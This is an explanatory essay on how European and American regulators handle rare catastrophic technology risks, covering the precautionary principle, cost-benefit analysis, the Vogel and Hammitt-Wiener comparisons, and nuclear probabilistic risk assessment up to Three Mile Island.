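# Which risk-regulation traditions handle rare catastrophic technology risks well

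## Rare catastrophic risks and the tools for regulating them

Governments regulate risk to limit the harm that people and companies can do to others through industry, products and technology. Most risk regulation deals with frequent hazards such as car crashes and workplace injuries, so officials can count the victims each year and see whether a rule has helped. A smaller part deals with hazards that may never occur but could be ruinous if they do: a reactor meltdown, an escaped laboratory organism, an offshore blowout, a gas that destroys the ozone layer. The United States and the countries of Europe have regulated these hazards for decades and have developed different regulatory traditions, meaning lasting patterns in how a country or sector decides when to act on a risk, who must prove what, and how officials enforce the rules. Scholars have long disputed whether Europe has been more precautionary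 than the United States, meaning whether it has acted earlier and more strictly. But a strict early rule can still fail, or cost far more than it was worth.

### How much anyone can know

A rare catastrophic risk is a small or unknown chance of very severe, possibly irreversible harm, with little or no accident record. Some writers use "catastrophe" only for much larger events. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, count only those that kill at least five billion people. No regulator has a record with events that large, so evidence about regulators has to come from smaller disasters and may not apply to the largest ones.

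Analysts know much more about some of these risks than others. In the best case they have a probability, say a one in 100,000 chance of death from some activity. The economist Frank Knight, writing in 1921, kept the word "risk" for these measurable cases. He called the rest "uncertainty", which later writers usually take to mean that people can name the possible outcomes but cannot put probabilities on them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *‘We simply do not know’*, uses "bounded uncertainty" for a middle case, where analysts can say that the chance of disaster is between 1% and 10% but have no grounds for picking a figure within that range. The most extreme case is ignorance, where nobody can say what the harm would be, let alone how likely it is.

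Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that ordinary regulation rarely has to deal with ignorance about which harms are possible. A regulator reviewing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and what it costs. Carpenter and colleagues think the list of possible harms from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) is incomplete. They sort catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but never seen, and those that have already happened. They warn against inferring future risks only from the last group.

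People can identify a previously unimagined hazard before it does any damage. In 2024 the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program gave insurers a scenario in which a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta scatters 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium downwind, and told them to estimate their losses. Carpenter and colleagues propose doing something similar for AI routinely, with one team writing detailed scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimating likelihoods and damages. The proposal has a mathematical model behind it but no track record yet. Estimating the likelihoods seems harder than estimating the damages, and the Atlanta exercise asked insurers only for losses.

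### The regulator's choices

A government can act before harm occurs or after it. The main tool for acting afterward is liability, which lets the activity go ahead and makes the firm pay for any damage it causes. The prospect of paying should make firms careful, and officials need to know very little about the technology. Liability works poorly for rare catastrophes because the damage can exceed what the firm is able to pay. If a plant has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million a year, and society gains from any precaution that removes the danger for less than that. But a firm worth $1 billion can lose only $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on precautions. Compulsory insurance narrows this gap if an insurer is willing to write the policy.

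To act before harm occurs, regulators usually require prior approval, which means permission to build, sell or operate something. This requirement also determines who must supply the evidence (the burden of proof). According to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), countries that require marketing authorisation treat a product as dangerous until businesses have done the scientific work to show that it is safe. Even in Europe, however, consumers and their associations must in most cases demonstrate the danger themselves, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives, according to *The precautionary principle*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the European Union's official law site.

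Developers are best placed to produce evidence about the risks of their technology, which is a reason to put the burden of proof on them. But as Sunstein (2003) observes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, how heavy that burden is depends on what they must show. "No appreciable risk" and "less than one chance in a million per year" are very different standards, and some technologies could meet neither.

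Rules also differ in form. A prescriptive rule specifies the equipment or procedure, such as a particular valve that must be tested every two weeks. Inspectors can check compliance quickly, but the rule protects only against the failures its drafters foresaw. A goal-setting rule specifies the safety result and leaves the operator to choose and justify the means. The justification is often a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Goal-setting rules suit a technology that changes faster than officials can write rules. They also require officials who understand the technology well enough to reject a bad argument, and for rare disasters those officials cannot count accidents to check whether the operator met the goal.

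### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Precaution means acting on a risk before anyone has proved the harm. The best-known statement of this principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". This is the weak form of the principle, and it does not shift the burden of proof or ban anything.

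The strong form holds that an activity must wait until someone has shown it to be safe. Environmentalists, scientists and officials who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 went most of the way there. They dropped the limit to serious or irreversible damage and put the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity. Between the poles lie several positions, which the legal scholar Richard Stewart, whom Sunstein cites, sorted by what they require:

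- Uncertainty about a substantial harm should not preclude regulation.
- Regulators should add a margin of safety, holding an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm.
- Developers must use the best available technology unless they can show that there is no appreciable risk.
- Regulators must prohibit the activity unless developers can show the same.

The European Commission's 2000 Communication sets out a fairly weak version of the precautionary principle, with some provisions for moving toward a stronger one. Officials may invoke the principle only after they have identified a potentially dangerous effect, evaluated the science as fully as possible, and found that the data do not allow them to determine the risk with enough certainty. Their measures should be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier measures. The measures should also be based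 on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, open to review, and able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. The Commission rejected zero risk as an aim and accepted that doing nothing can be the right response. It also held that public health outweighs economic considerations.

Two features of this scheme matter for rare catastrophes. First, officials must identify a harmful effect before they apply the principle, so they cannot use it against hazards that nobody has imagined. Second, its measures are provisional but have no fixed expiry date. They last as long as the science stays inconclusive and the risk seems too high to impose on society. More toxicology can resolve the uncertainty about a chemical, but research may not produce the missing data on a disaster that has never happened for decades, and a provisional measure can become permanent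 without anyone deciding that it should.

Sunstein's 2003 article is the standard attack on the strong form of the precautionary principle. It objects that strong precaution gives no guidance at all, whereas the usual complaint was that it costs too much. Regulation carries risks too, so a principle that forbids every uncertain risk forbids both the activity and its regulation. A ban on nuclear power probably means burning more coal, which pollutes the air and contributes to global warming. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from people who will die waiting. A costly limit on arsenic in public water may push households onto private wells with more arsenic in them. Sunstein thinks people find the principle workable only because they look at one risk at a time, usually the new, man-made or memorable one.

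The objection that the precautionary principle is paralysing seems right about the strong form as Sunstein defines it, where almost any scientifically plausible risk triggers strict controls. It doesn't apply to the weak form, which Sunstein calls a truism, though a useful one against industries that demand proof of harm before any rule. The objection also depends on ignoring the size of the risks. Regulators who consider magnitude can still choose between an option that threatens a few deaths and one that threatens a city.

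### Cost-benefit analysis and its limits

Cost-benefit analysis is the obvious way to take the size of a potential loss into account. Regulators choose rules by comparing their expected benefits with their expected costs, usually in money. For a rule that makes a catastrophe less likely, the expected benefit is the reduction in probability multiplied by the loss the catastrophe would cause. The method's reputation for hostility to regulation is undeserved for catastrophic risks.

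In a 2004 book on catastrophe, the judge Richard Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion, using $50,000 for each of 12 billion present and future lives. At that value, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $600 million. Posner deliberately chose a low figure to show that even a low valuation supports serious precautions. Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, noted that US agencies were then using about $7 million per life. That puts the six billion people alive at the time at $42 quadrillion and makes the same reduction in risk worth $42 billion.

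Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion without counting future generations. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the coming century: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give a risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American alive today would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such an event within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. On those numbers, ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more prevention than governments now fund. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the inputs are expert judgement, but add that risks above some low value are often enough to justify prevention.

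Farber (2022) argues in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that cost-benefit analysis works when analysts can quantify probabilities with reasonable confidence. When they cannot, leaving out a potential catastrophe may seriously skew the result. Tail risk, the risk of the least likely and most extreme outcomes, can then determine the result, as the economist Martin Weitzman argued about climate change.

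Analysts can sometimes work around missing probabilities. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, they don't need the probabilities, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Sunstein calls this breakeven analysis and concedes that it fails when the range runs from nothing to extinction. Agencies can also wait for better data. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the US government's instructions to agencies on regulatory analysis, listed this option with a warning that delay has costs. But an agency without probabilities cannot work out those costs either.

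For these cases, Sunstein (2006) defends a narrower principle in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*: a possible catastrophe is reason enough for governments to guard against the worst case. He argues this because people sometimes fail to grasp the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, politicians delay when costs are immediate and benefits come much later, and uncertainty differs from risk. The principle stops well short of maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls that rule generally terrible for regulation and attractive only under special conditions, one of which is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. The philosopher John Rawls also qualified the rule, holding that it fits best when probabilities are missing, the worst outcome is intolerable, and the chooser cares little about the gains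 forgone. Most real cases fail the last condition. On Sunstein's account, removing every worst case from AI would also remove extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

The narrower principle escapes the paralysis objection when only one of the options could end in catastrophe. When both could, it helps no more than the strong form did, and someone still has to compare the two dangers. The choice between nuclear power and coal is arguably such a case. Wiener's review gives a purer example, in which an attempt to deflect an asteroid might make the collision worse.

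### Why success is hard to see

Whichever tool a regulator picks, a clean record says surprisingly little about whether it worked. Let $p$ be the chance of a disaster in one trial, for example one plant running for one year. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no disaster in $N$ of them is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have been only 5% likely:

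$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

To show a rate below one in a million, then, a regulator needs about three million trials without an event.

An imaginary industry of 500 plants that runs for 40 years without a disaster accumulates 20,000 plant-years. The upper bound on its disaster rate is then 3/20,000, or about one in 6,700 per plant-year, so its perfect record is compatible with a danger 150 times the one-in-a-million target. The industry would need 6,000 years to reach three million plant-years.

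Comparing regulators is no easier. Suppose one country has a true accident rate of one in a million per plant-year, another has a rate ten times worse, and each has run plants for 20,000 plant-years. The safer country has a 98% chance of a clean record and the other has an 82% chance, so usually both records will be clean. A single accident would not reliably show which country is safer either, since even the safer one has a 2% chance of at least one accident.

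Real trials are also less independent than the formula requires. Plants share designs, suppliers and inspectors, and one earthquake can strike several at once, so 20,000 plant-years may provide much less information than 20,000 independent trials would. For a hazard that would hit the whole world at once, each year counts as only one trial. About 80 years without a nuclear war give an upper bound of just under 4% a year, and at that rate such a war would be almost certain within a century. Shulman and Thornley cite estimates of 0.02% to 0.5% a year for a war between the United States and Russia, all of which are consistent with the record.

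Rare catastrophes leave few past accidents to study, so regulators need other evidence. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident by combining the probabilities of the part failures and other events that could lead to it. Parts fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, but the estimate omits any sequence of events they did not think of. Investigators can also study near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

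### Why societies neglect the rarest dangers

A shortage of evidence would matter less if governments erred on the side of caution, but *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) argues that they tend to take too little care over the rarest disasters. The title plays on the "tragedy of the commons", in which people who share a pasture or a fishery each take too much and ruin it together. Depletion usually brings warnings, such as smaller catches or rising prices, and many communities have learned from these to restrain themselves, but a rare catastrophe may come without warning.

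Wiener names three mechanisms that lead to the neglect of rare catastrophic risks. Under the unavailability heuristic, people judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples, and an unprecedented disaster has none. Mass numbing is the failure of concern to grow with the number of victims. Underdeterrence is a worse form of the liability problem, because penalties after the event don't deter anyone if the damage would exceed what the responsible party owns or would destroy the courts as well. Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks, reversing the usual pattern.

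Wiener's own 2005 review cites evidence against a blanket claim that people neglect rare risks. Research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others found that people sometimes overstate rare and dreaded risks and neglect routine ones. People may overstate some rare risks and neglect others because they worry more about disasters they can picture vividly. Nuclear accidents were easy to picture from the start, whereas a thinning ozone layer was not. If that is right, rarity alone does not predict whether the public will worry too little or too much.

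Wiener also argued in 2016 that the best case for governments to act early is the inability to learn from experience, more than uncertainty as such. Many uncertain hazards allow trial and error. A regulator can let a doubtful product onto the market, watch what happens and withdraw it if necessary. This approach fails when the first error is unbearable or irreversible. Reactors, oil wells and chemical plants fall in between, because an accident in one country is terrible but other countries can still learn from it. The argument for acting early should therefore be weaker for them than for a hazard that could strike only once.

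### Four tests of good handling

Judging a regulator takes several kinds of evidence, because no single number is enough. The choice of cases also matters. Wiener criticized Jared Diamond's *Collapse*, a history of societies that destroyed themselves, for studying mainly failures, which left Diamond unable to test why some societies failed and others survived. A study of only famous accidents would have the same problem. Four questions apply to every case, from nuclear power to climate change.

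1. Did anyone notice the hazard before it did serious harm? Noticing and acting are separate achievements, and years can pass between them.

2. Did severe outcomes fall against a fair comparator? That could be another country, a similar industry under different rules, or the trend before the rule came in. Where severe outcomes are too few to count, near misses and smaller accidents have to stand in for them. They are weaker evidence, because the causes of small accidents may differ from the causes of large ones.

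3. What did the protection cost? The bill includes money, benefits that people went without, and any new danger the rule created, such as the pollution from coal plants that ran in place of reactors.

4. Did the regulator correct its errors in both directions, tightening rules that had missed a danger and loosening those that answered a false alarm? Some false alarms are unavoidable. Diamond argued that a warning system sensitive enough to catch the real dangers will sometimes go off for nothing, while Posner worried that too many false alarms would teach the public to stop listening.

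## Whether Europe has been more precautionary than the United States

Officials on both sides of the Atlantic have described Europe as more cautious. In 1999 the European Union's trade commissioner, Pascal Lamy, said that Americans allow a product when nobody has proved a risk, whereas Europeans refuse to authorise it "if there is a chance of risk". *Whose Precaution After All?* (Wiener, 2003) quotes Lamy as an example of the conventional view. In 2003 John Graham, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, told European regulators that the US government considered the precautionary principle "a mythical concept, perhaps like a unicorn" (Morag-Levine, 2014, *The History of Precaution*). The rules may differ less than the speeches, and the two main studies of the rules reach different conclusions about how much.

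### Vogel's case for a reversal

In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel argues that American health, safety and environmental rules were usually stricter than European ones for the three decades before about 1990, and that European rules have usually been stricter since.

The United States has a strong early record of precaution. In 1962 it adopted the world's strictest standards for approving new medicines, and in 1970 it became the first country to strictly control car emissions (Vogel, *How the United States Became a Regulatory Laggard*, Scholars Strategy Network brief). It began restricting lead in gasoline in 1975 and banned non-essential uses of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1978. It also took a leading part in the 1973 treaty on trade in endangered species and the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer.

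After 1990 the European Union banned hormones in beef and milk production and antibiotics in animal feed, restricted hazardous materials in electronic goods, and adopted stricter rules than the United States on genetically modified crops, industrial chemicals and climate change. It also took over the lead on treaties, backing the Kyoto Protocol on climate and a 2001 convention on long-lasting pollutants, neither of which the United States ratified. When Vogel wrote the Scholars Strategy Network brief, the United States had passed no major environmental law since the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990.

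Only some of these cases are literal reversals. Morag-Levine notes that Vogel uses that description only for hazards that the United States had regulated earlier and more strictly than Europe, such as toxic chemicals and ozone depletion. Neither side had strict rules on climate change or genetically modified food in the earlier period.

Vogel attributes the change to public opinion, the preferences of government leaders and the criteria for making policy. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, also called *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), Vogel writes that since about 1990 alarm over politically unacceptable risks has been more frequent and more intense in Europe than in the United States. Surveys suggested that Americans had become more satisfied than Europeans with their existing rules. Efforts by Republicans to weaken the American rules, and by Democrats and campaign groups to strengthen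 them, mostly failed.

Political leaders changed too. Some of the largest expansions of American environmental regulation came under Republican presidents Richard Nixon and George H. W. Bush, but from the mid-1990s Republicans in Congress strongly opposed new rules. Meanwhile, European leaders tied the growth of the single market to steadily stricter standards, often with support from conservatives. Sweden, Finland and Austria, which all favoured strict environmental rules, joined the European Union in 1995.

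The criteria an agency uses to set policy affect which mistakes it tries hardest to avoid. A false positive is a rule against something harmless, and a false negative is a failure to regulate a real danger. American procedures and court rulings increasingly required rigorous risk assessment, which guards against false positives. After a series of policy failures that many people blamed on lax rules, European officials turned to the precautionary principle to reduce false negatives.

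This last explanation matters most for rare catastrophes, because a single false negative can be ruinous, but it doesn't fit the dates well. In its 1980 Benzene decision, the US Supreme Court held that the federal workplace safety agency must demonstrate a "significant risk" before regulating. Around the same time, Presidents Carter and Reagan ordered agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of new rules. The European Union began similar assessments in 2001. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, conclude from these dates that changing criteria cannot explain a shift around 1990. That seems a little too strong, since new procedures can take years to change what agencies do. But American agencies already faced these demands in the 1980s, when Vogel still rates American rules as stricter.

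Vogel does not claim that stricter regulation made people better off. The Regulatory Review essay leaves open whether European or American policies did more for people's welfare.

### A random sample of risks

Vogel chose prominent cases, and anyone who chooses the cases can find support for almost any pattern. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tried to avoid this problem by drawing risks at random. They collected 11,992 entries from 403 lists of risks in 252 sources, mostly academic research on how people perceive danger. After removing entries about other parts of the world and merging duplicates, they had 2,878 distinct risks, from which they drew 100.

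Two researchers then compared the rules on each risk for every year from 1970 to 2004. A year scored +1 if Europe's rules were stricter, −1 if the American rules were stricter, and 0 if they were equally strict or the researchers could not tell. Acting early also counted, because the side that regulated first gained a point every year until the other caught up. The researchers rated their confidence in each score from 0 to 3 and used these ratings to calculate a second set of scores that gave less weight to doubtful judgements.

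Consider an invented solvent that factories use to clean metal parts. The United States limited workers' exposure to it before 1970. Europe adopted the same limit in 1985 and banned the solvent in 1995, while the United States kept its limit. The solvent scores −1 for each of the 15 years from 1970 to 1984, 0 for the next ten years and +1 for the last ten, so its average is

$$\frac{15(-1) + 10(0) + 10(+1)}{35} \approx -0.14$$

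which is a slight American lead. Now suppose the researchers found little about European rules in the early years and gave those scores a confidence of 1 out of 3, but were fully confident about the ban. The first 15 years then count for −5 instead of −15, and the average becomes +0.14, a slight European lead. Both averages also conceal the fact that the solvent is a complete reversal of the kind Vogel describes.

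### What the scores showed

Across all 100 risks and 35 years, the average was +0.04 with the confidence weights and −0.02 without them. Hammitt and colleagues could not distinguish either figure from zero, but the histories of the individual risks varied widely.

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
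| Shift toward greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shift toward greater American strictness | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

The 33 ties include 12 risks for which the researchers found no information about rules on either side, possibly because neither side had any. Only five of the 21 shifts toward Europe were full reversals, in which the United States started stricter and Europe ended up stricter. In nine, the two sides started equally strict, and in seven they ended up equally strict. One risk fully reversed in the other direction.

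The timing partly fits Vogel's account. The balance of precaution barely changed until about 1990 and then shifted toward Europe, but by 2004 the European lead was still below 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. Between the first five years and the last five, the average score rose by 0.06 with the confidence weights and by 0.12 without them. The same change would result if three to six of every hundred risks switched completely from American to European leadership.

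Hammitt and colleagues call this limited support for the reversal hypothesis, which seems fair. If each of the 35 shifts had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 would occur about three times in ten. A sample of this size can rule out a wholesale overall shift toward greater precaution in Europe relative to the United States, but it cannot reliably distinguish a small shift from none.

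Scoring errors could bias the result in either direction. Scoring unknown cases as ties makes the two sides look more alike than they were. But because the team worked in the United States, it could find old American rules more easily than old European ones. This may have exaggerated the early American lead and therefore the later drift toward Europe. One of the two researchers also systematically gave scores more favourable to Europe, by 0.10 on average, which is more than the whole weighted shift. Both sets of scores still showed the same drift after 1990.

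### The 2013 exchange

The study reappeared in *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), edited by Wiener, Hammitt, Michael Rogers and Peter Sand, alongside about a dozen case studies of particular risks. In 2013 the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* published five reviews of this book and Vogel's, along with replies. Both camps agreed that their conclusions differed mainly because they had studied different cases.

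Vogel defended a narrower claim about important health, safety and environmental risks that come largely from business decisions. In response, Wiener and colleagues re-examined their sample of 100 risks and judged that business had directly or indirectly caused at least 80 of them. All five full reversals toward Europe were among those 80, which raised their share from 5% to 6%. The re-analysis was preliminary and tested the most literal version of Vogel's thesis. Vogel also counts cases such as climate change, where neither side had strict rules at first and Europe then moved ahead. The study's nine shifts from parity to European leadership fit that description.

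In the same reply, Wiener and colleagues slightly overstate the results. They write that "almost as many" risks shifted toward the United States as toward Europe, but the figures were 14 and 21.

Vogel and one of the reviewers, Adam Burgess, suggested that the shift toward greater European precaution would look larger if the study gave important risks more weight. Wiener and colleagues answered that tobacco and fine particles in the air were arguably the most important risks in either book, measured by illness and death, and that the United States had become more precautionary than Europe on both. They thought it highly implausible that the few risks behind the European trend mattered enough to outweigh the rest. This answer is good for hazards that kill people every year but weaker for catastrophes, where the possible losses are so unequal that one risk could outweigh dozens of ordinary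 ones. Wiener and colleagues also concede that Europe has been more precautionary on climate change.

The exchange was also about whether precaution consists of what governments say or what they enact. Burgess acknowledged the stronger evidence in *The Reality of Precaution*. Wiener and colleagues report that Burgess was still "inclined to side with Vogel's approach", which seemed to Burgess to fit the character of European policy better. Burgess and Bill Durodié both criticized the book for missing the overall picture by focusing on details. According to the reply, Winn (2013) wrote in *Precautionary Schemes* that her own assessment was "impressionistic" and less rigorous than Wiener's work, but she also found Vogel's account more congenial. Another reviewer, Maria Weimer, praised the book's random sampling.

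Wiener and colleagues replied that speeches about a precautionary European identity are not evidence about policy, and that relative precaution had not changed for most individual risks. They are right that an impression of Europe's character cannot overturn findings from a random sample. But their own evidence is only somewhat closer to practice, since Hammitt and colleagues concede in their 2005 paper that the scores reflect "announced standards more than actual standards in practice". If one side habitually wrote strict rules and enforced them loosely, it would look more precautionary than it was.

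### Where the United States was stricter

Mad cow disease is the clearest exception to the view that Europe is more cautious than the United States. This fatal brain disease of cattle can pass to people as variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, and officials feared that blood donors might spread the human form. The United States was stricter than Europe on imports of British beef and especially on blood donations, for which the Food and Drug Administration adopted a highly restrictive policy with "precautionary" in its title. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, compare this case with hormones in beef, where Europe was stricter.

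Vogel left the blood policy out of his comparison because business had not caused the risk. Wiener and colleagues object that farms, feed makers, hospitals and blood banks are businesses too. The objection is persuasive, and it shows how much the general pattern depends on which risks a scholar compares. Wiener and colleagues also cite tobacco smoke, fine particle pollution and terrorism as examples of greater American precaution.

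The blood case also shows why strictness is a poor measure of success. Turning away donors may prevent infections, but it also reduces the supply of blood. Judging the policy would require estimates of both effects, which cannot be derived from the finding that the American rule was stricter.

No general theory accounts well for which side worried about which risk. Wiener and Rogers tested whether each side had tailored its rules to the merits of the case, and whether the differences came from political systems, perceptions of risk, trade protectionism or legal systems, but none of these five explanations fully accounted for the pattern. Wiener and colleagues put more weight on particular crises and on the people and institutions involved in each decision. The debate mattered outside universities because American and European negotiators were discussing a transatlantic trade agreement at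 the time. In a policy brief written during the talks, Fabry and Garbasso (2014) argued that claims of a more precautionary Europe rested largely on stereotypes.

### Permission to regulate

Both books reject the idea that fixed national cultures or legal traditions explain the differences. Morag-Levine thinks the books dismissed legal tradition too quickly, because they treated precaution only as how early and strictly governments act. The precautionary principle can also mean that the state is allowed to regulate before the science is settled, whether or not it does so, and most transatlantic disputes of the early 2000s were about whether regulators had this permission.

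Morag-Levine traces the disagreement to the nineteenth century. Under the common law of Britain and the United States, judges decided nuisance disputes, such as complaints about a factory's fumes, and so had the final say on which risks justified interference. Continental governments gave administrators more freedom to decide. Morag-Levine sees the same contrast today between American courts, which examine an agency's evidence closely, and European courts, which tend to defer to officials' assessments of risk. Britain fits this explanation less well because it shares the common law with the United States but has often regulated differently.

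An agency that must prove a significant risk will struggle to do so for a disaster that has never happened, so this difference could matter more for rare catastrophes than the average strictness of rules. However, American law has sometimes supported early action. Wiener points to court decisions in the 1970s that upheld precautionary regulation under the Clean Air Act and the Endangered Species Act, and to the much older requirement that new medicines pass a safety review before sale. The United States has often written precaution into particular laws without adopting a general principle. Whether an American regulator can act early therefore depends heavily on the statute, and there may be no suitable statute for a new technology.

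### Rules that cross the Atlantic

Comparing Europe and the United States is harder because they copy each other, a process Wiener calls "hybridization". The European Union took up impact assessment after the United States had used it for two decades. Vogel notes in The Regulatory Review that California and other American states adopted measures modelled on European ones while federal policymaking was stalled, and that many global companies applied European product standards everywhere, including in the United States.

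Hammitt and colleagues may have missed part of the shift that Vogel describes because American states borrowed European rules. For each risk, they compared the United States with the most precautionary country in Western Europe, and they counted a state's rules when these were earlier or stricter than the federal ones. Vogel mainly compared federal rules with European Union rules. If California copied a European rule and Congress did nothing, Hammitt and colleagues could record a tie where Vogel would see a European lead.

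Copying each other's rules also makes governments' results harder to compare. When two governments share rules and their companies sell the same products in both places, similar accident records are weak evidence of which regulatory tradition works better. Differences in outcome are most informative for hazards that the two sides regulated differently, and scholars have to establish case by case which hazards those are.

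### What strictness leaves out

Hammitt and colleagues acknowledge the 100-risk study's most serious limits for judging catastrophic risk. They dated each rule from its enactment and did not examine whether companies complied or whether the rule worked. They gave every risk equal weight, so the average difference could have been zero even if one side had been stricter on all the large dangers and the other on all the small ones. They also did not establish when people first became aware of each risk, so a government that acted at the first warning would get the same score as one that ignored warnings for ten years if both enacted their rules in the same year.

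The study therefore cannot show who noticed hazards in time, whose rules reduced severe harm, or at what cost. Few of the 100 risks were potential catastrophes. The sample included 17 occupational risks and eight recreational ones, but only three from energy production and one classed as global. Europe was stricter on the global risk in all 35 years, and the two sides were almost equally strict on energy. But one risk is far too few to support a claim about how Europe handles global dangers, and the energy scores do not measure how safely reactors were run.

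The scores also stop in 2004. By 2013 Wiener and colleagues were studying a smaller sample of 30 risks in more depth, partly to test explanations for the pattern. The United States and the European Union have both since moved toward deregulation. In January 2025 a presidential order required US agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal for each new one they proposed, and in February 2025 the European Commission proposed the first of several "omnibus" packages to reduce the regulatory burden on companies. Because the scores measure relative strictness, they can miss such a change. If both sides weaken their rules on a hazard by the same amount, its score stays the same.

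## Nuclear power: risk targets, licensing and peer inspection

A large power reactor contains enough radioactive material to make the surrounding region uninhabitable for years. Operators can stop the chain reaction in seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of full power, and melts if it isn't cooled. Regulators had to judge how likely a meltdown was before any large commercial plant had suffered a major accident. The world's reactors have since run for about 20,000 reactor-years, long enough to compare some early estimates with what happened.

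### Layers of protection

The basic safeguard is defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection that should each still work if the others fail. In most reactors, metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel and its pipes enclose the tubes, and a thick concrete containment building encloses the vessel. Emergency systems pump in water if normal cooling stops. Evacuation plans are for use if everything else fails.

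The layers protect much less if one event can break several of them. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to electrical cables. Many of the emergency cooling systems depended on those cables, so the fire disabled several layers at once. The operators improvised another way to get water into the reactor, and the core survived.

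Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely such sequences are. Analysts draw an event tree, which starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard. For example, suppose a hypothetical plant loses power from the grid once every 50 years. Its backup diesel generators fail one time in 100. If they do, a steam-driven pump can cool the core until its control batteries run out, but the pump fails one time in 20. Even when the pump works, the operators fail to restore power in time one time in 10.

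| Diesels | Steam-driven pump | Power back in time | Core | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | 0.0198 |
| Fail | Works | Yes | Safe | 0.000171 |
| Fail | Works | No | Damaged | 0.000019 |
| Fail | Fails | Too late | Damaged | 0.00001 |

Adding the two damaged branches gives

$$0.02 \times 0.01 \times (0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.1) = 2.9 \times 10^{-5}$$

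or about one in 34,500 per reactor-year. The failure rate for the diesels comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to its possible causes, such as an empty fuel tank or a valve that a technician left shut. A full assessment repeats the exercise for pipe breaks, fires, earthquakes and many other starting events, then adds up the results.

Small changes in the assumptions can change the answer a lot. Suppose the plant has two diesels and each fails one time in ten. If their failures are independent, both fail one time in 100, as above. Now suppose that a flood or a bad batch of fuel also disables both one time in 20. The pair then fails about six times in 100, and the frequency of core damage rises to one in 5,800, even though neither diesel is less reliable on its own.

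### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen directed the first full assessment of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study, for the US government. It appeared in 1975, the year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over reactor safety from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had also promoted nuclear power. Rasmussen's team analysed two plants and estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. They expected most melts to kill few people or none. The executive summary was even more reassuring, stating that an accident killing 1,000 people was about as likely to come from 100 reactors as from a meteorite.

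Critics attacked both the numbers and the comparison, and the NRC asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In 1978 the panel endorsed the method and urged the NRC to use it more. But it also found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty, and it could not tell whether the team's probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not consider the overall risk estimate reliable.

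The dispute over the overall risk estimate distracted from a more useful finding by Rasmussen's team, that small leaks, routine equipment failures and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe. Licensing reviews had concentrated on the large break. Two months after the NRC's statement, about half the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania because of a small leak and a human error.

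The accident began when the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators did not realise that cooling water was escaping. An instrument falsely indicated that there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps. The containment held, and people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, roughly a tenth of a chest X-ray.

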